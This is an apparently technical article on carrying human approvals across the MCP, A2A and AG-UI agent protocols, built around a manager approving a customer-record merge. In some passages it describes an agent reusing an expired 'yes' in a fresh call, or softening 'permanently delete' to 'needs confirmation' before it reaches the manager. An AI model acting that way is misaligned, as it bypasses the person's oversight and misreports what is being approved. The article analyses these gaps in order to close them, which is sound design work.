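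`time up + time to decide + time down < lifetime of the request state`

If the question takes 10 seconds to reach the manager and the answer takes 10 seconds to return, the manager has 280 seconds to decide. The manager doesn't know this and may be in a meeting:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The records server asks for confirmation, and the A2A task and the AG-UI run both pause |
| 10:05 | The request state expires, but the screen still shows the question |
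| 13:00 | The manager approves |
| 13:00 | The data agent repeats the call, and the server rejects the expired state |

The data agent now has to start again. If it sends up a new question, the manager sees the same request a second time and may again answer too late. A manager who checks messages twice a day might never approve the merge in time.

The data agent could instead make a fresh call and copy the old "yes" into the new form. This defeats the purpose of the limit, even if the arguments have not changed. A colleague may have added an order or a note to C-2210 since 10:00, which the manager would not have known about when approving the deletion.

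The server's developer could make the state last for a day, but that would give an attacker or a faulty client longer to misuse it and would complicate updates. Körbächer advises developers to give the state format a version number and to keep old verification keys for as long as clients may return. Otherwise, a server that updates overnight could reject an approval that arrives the next morning.

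For questions that may wait for hours, MCP's Tasks extension is a better choice, because the client sends the answer to a stored task instead of returning a short-lived state. Caldeira likewise says that long-running work belongs in the extension, not in the repeated-call pattern. With the extension, the server needs storage again, and both sides must support the extension. The server should still check whether the records have changed before it deletes anything.

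Under the requirements from Reddy and colleagues, a question could also time out. An agent still without an answer would then have to stop the part of the job that needed one, so the data agent could not guess. But the draft doesn't require anyone to tell the manager when a question times out.

### One click, two merges

A reply can also arrive more than once, and each protocol handles duplicates differently:

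| Reply | What identifies it | Protection against duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| AG-UI answer | The interrupt's identifier | The agent must not act twice on identical answers |
| A2A message | The message's identifier | The agent may use the identifier to detect duplicates |
| MCP repeated call | The request state, if there is one | The server must enforce single use if the action requires it |
| MCP task answer | The question's key | The server may ignore answers to closed questions |

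According to May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, quoted in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", so a repeated call may have a further effect.

These identifiers also aren't carried from one protocol to the next. Suppose the manager clicks once, and the assistant sends the approval to the data agent. The connection fails before any confirmation arrives, so the assistant sends the approval again. If its software gives the second message a new identifier, the data agent receives what look like two separate approvals and may make two MCP calls. Each call must have its own request number, so those numbers can't be used to detect the duplicate.

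Deleting a record twice does no extra harm, but the merge also moves loyalty points. C-1041 has 120 points, C-2210 has 80 and C-3387 has none, so the correct total is 200. If the second call starts before the first has deleted C-2210, the server could add the 80 points twice and end with 280.

The records server is in the best position to prevent this, by putting a single-use identifier in the request state. Every copy of the manager's answer then reaches the server with the same identifier, no matter which hop created the duplicate. This fails if the data agent handles an expired state by making fresh calls and copying in the old answer, because each fresh call receives a new identifier and the server can't detect that the answers came from the same click.

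### What a shared trace identifier can show

If the merge goes wrong, engineers at the three companies need to find the matching entries in their logs. They can use W3C Trace Context, a web standard for linking the steps of a request across programs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for monitoring software, supports it. Each program records its work as spans, which have a start and an end, and passes on a value like this:

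```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0b52a9d84f6e93b1c07d5e2f8a46-5b08c47d0e9b2f65-01
```

The first part is a version number. The second identifies the whole trace and stays the same at every hop. The third identifies the operation that made the call, and the last includes a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded trace data.

An MCP client puts the trace context in the `_meta` field of its request. MCP's proposal reserves the key names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` and exempts them from the prefixes that `_meta` keys normally need. The official C# library already used these names. According to MCP's release announcement, a trace can now start in the host, follow a tool call through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree.

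The counterparts in the other protocols are less uniform:

- **A2A.** An enterprise guide from A2A recommends that clients and servers pass the trace in ordinary HTTP headers. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes a framework that does so, which gives the spans on both sides of a call the same trace identifier. Aion publishes its own A2A extension for tracing. It sends the trace only downstream, and servers should not return it in their responses.
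- **AG-UI.** An application that sends its run inputs over HTTP can use the same header. The approval arrives in a new run, so the developer has to decide whether that run continues the old trace.

The trace that links agents' records can break without stopping their work. *fix* (syn-zhu, 2026), a proposed code change for the agent platform kagent, reported that the platform's controller dropped HTTP headers, including `traceparent`, on the way to its agents, so their records would not have joined the caller's trace. A pause for a person's answer can also break the trace. Each MCP retry is a separate request, so if a data agent starts a new trace when the manager answers at 13:00, the answer and the question end up in different traces.

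Even an unbroken trace tells the manager very little. Each company keeps its own log of the merge:

| Company | What its log might show for trace 7c1e… |
|---|---|
| Assistant's developer | Delegated "merge duplicate customers", then received a "yes" |
| Data company | Called `merge_customers` with three record numbers |
| Records company | Asked for confirmation, moved 80 points and deleted two records |

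The identifier shows that these entries belong together, but it doesn't give anyone access to them. Monitoring software can draw a single tree only if all three companies send their spans to the same place, which competing vendors have little reason to do. The logs may also lack important details, because many systems record only a sample of traces, and a span can omit the arguments. In a dispute, the manager could speed up the search by giving each company the identifier and asking for its records, but each company could still refuse to share them.

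Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents that run on Kubernetes, proposes using the trace's `baggage` field to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. The records company would then receive the manager's identifier, which it might not need. Baggage also has no signature of its own, so any agent along the way could change the identifier. The identifier is useful for finding log entries but doesn't prove who approved the deletion.

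Better logs would help too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires audit records to include at least the agent, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that connects related events. The logs must also reveal tampering. But they don't have to include the text the manager saw, or whether a person or a program gave the answer.

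### An approval that names the task

One remedy is to send the manager's decision as a signed object instead of a "yes" that each agent translates. AGNTCY gives an example based on existing standards for web tokens. Adapted to the merge, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.company.example",
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "exp": 1796662800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-data-agent's-key" },
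  "act": {
    "sub": "data-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "company-assistant" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "merge-17" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["merge", "delete"],
    "locations": ["https://records.example/mcp"],
    "datatypes": ["customer:C-2210", "customer:C-3387"]
  }]
}
```

The employer's identity service (`iss`) signs the object after the manager (`sub`) approves. The object expires at 17:00 UTC on December 7, 2026 (`exp`). The `cnf` field ties the object to a key that only the data agent holds, so another program that copied the object couldn't use it. The last field names the permitted actions and the two records. If the data agent added a third record to the call, the records server could detect that the manager's approval did not cover it.

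The nested `act` fields record the delegation chain. The outer entry is the agent now acting, and the inner one is the agent that delegated the work to it. The chain shows which agents took part, but not how each one changed the question. For example, a data agent could reduce "permanently delete two records" to "needs confirmation" and still appear correctly in the chain.

Reddy and colleagues call for a verifiable record of a request and its response that attributes each change to the hop that made it, which would also cover this gap. Someone checking the record could see that the data agent had removed the word "delete" and could detect that an agent had been left out. The record could help in a later dispute, but it would help the manager before the approval only if the manager's screen displayed the original wording.

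The approval object is only an illustration for now. AGNTCY's identity service doesn't issue it, and a working group is still specifying the format. AGNTCY identifies three missing pieces:

- a way for a client to declare, in an A2A message, which operation it wants
- a link between an approval in AGNTCY's policy system and A2A's auth-required state
- the format of the authorization object, with rules for checking it

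AGNTCY's current product can pause a tool call and send a notification to a person's device, naming the caller, the agent or service being called, and the tool. The approval covers a single hop and has a short time limit, so, like the request state, it would expire before the manager's three-hour meeting ended. A2A's longer pause could solve this once the two are linked.

The object also has drawbacks. The records company has to decide whether to trust the employer's identity service, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the service is trustworthy. It also learns the manager's email address and the names of the agents involved. Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting personal data in tokens, so a pseudonym for the manager would be better where the employer can later match it to a person.

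The object can't enforce the manager's overall aim, "Merge the duplicates, but don't lose any order history," because a server can't reliably check a tool call against free text. AGNTCY therefore treats the aim as context for the person deciding, and limits the enforceable permission to the named action, resource and task.

### AAuth and the route back to the user

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a broader change, in which every agent has its own identifier and signing key and signs every request. Under OAuth, a program gets a separate identifier from each service where its developer registers it, so an identifier issued by Google doesn't work at GitHub. Hardt argues that this suits software with a fixed list of services, but not agents that find new ones while they work.

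AAuth also changes how a service asks for a person's involvement. In the simplest case, the exchange has four steps:

1. The agent sends a signed request to the service.
2. The service replies that it has accepted the request but needs an interaction with the user.
3. The user completes the interaction, for example by giving consent in a browser.
4. The agent checks a "pending" address and receives the result.

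AAuth is also designed for chains. If one service needs permission to use another, the request for interaction is meant to travel back through the chain to the user. In the merge, the records server's request would pass through the data agent and the assistant to the manager. If both agents passed it on intact, the manager could respond to the original request instead of a summary. The agent can also check the pending address more than once, which suits slow answers better than a five-minute request state.

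Many of these interactions would go through a person server, which the user chooses to represent them. It handles consent and can log everything the agent requests during a "mission". A mission is an approved description of the job, such as "merge duplicate customers in the records service". During consent, the manager could ask whether C-3387 has any open orders, and the agent could explain or change its request. That kind of question is awkward to ask through an AG-UI interrupt.

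AAuth would not guarantee that a person decided, because under Hardt's draft the person server passes a request to a decision-maker who may be "human or AI". The resulting token could show that the manager's person server authorized the access, but not that the manager read anything. A token for a broad scope, such as editing customer records, would also not include the two record numbers. The records server could still need its own confirmation for the deletion.

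Each company can adopt parts of AAuth independently, but the full route back to the user works only if every hop supports it. Developers would have to manage signing keys and sign every request, and someone would have to run the person servers. Those servers would also collect a detailed history of each person's work. The draft partly limits this exposure by giving services only a reference to the mission and keeping the full description with the agent and the person server.

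Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, prefer to combine existing standards. They agree with Hardt that agents need verifiable identities and that access may require a person's approval during a job. Under their draft, an agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The click has to lead to a grant from an authorization server, which could ask the user to confirm on a phone. Under that rule, the data agent's `approved: true` is not enough to justify access to the bakery's records.

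In Kasselman and colleagues' approach, the phone confirmation uses an OpenID standard in which the client starts the exchange. They acknowledge that this doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises partway through a task, and that handling this case may require new specifications. Reusing existing standards is still easier for companies that already run OAuth servers. AAuth helps more with passing the question up the chain, while a task-bound object does more to protect the answer on the way down.

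All of these proposals are at an early stage. Version 09 of Hardt's draft dates from July 2026, lists no IETF working group and expires on January 5, 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The draft from Kasselman and colleagues expires on January 7, 2027.

There seem to be no published trials in which several vendors sent one question through MCP, A2A and AG-UI and brought the answer back. Caldeira's demonstration used a single MCP server and simulated the database change. AGNTCY's approval walkthrough has nine steps, and AGNTCY says five of them work today. A useful trial would give three vendors the bakery merge without letting them agree on private fields first. The testers could check whether the manager's screen named both records and the company asking to delete them, and whether the reply "only C-2210" reached the server intact.
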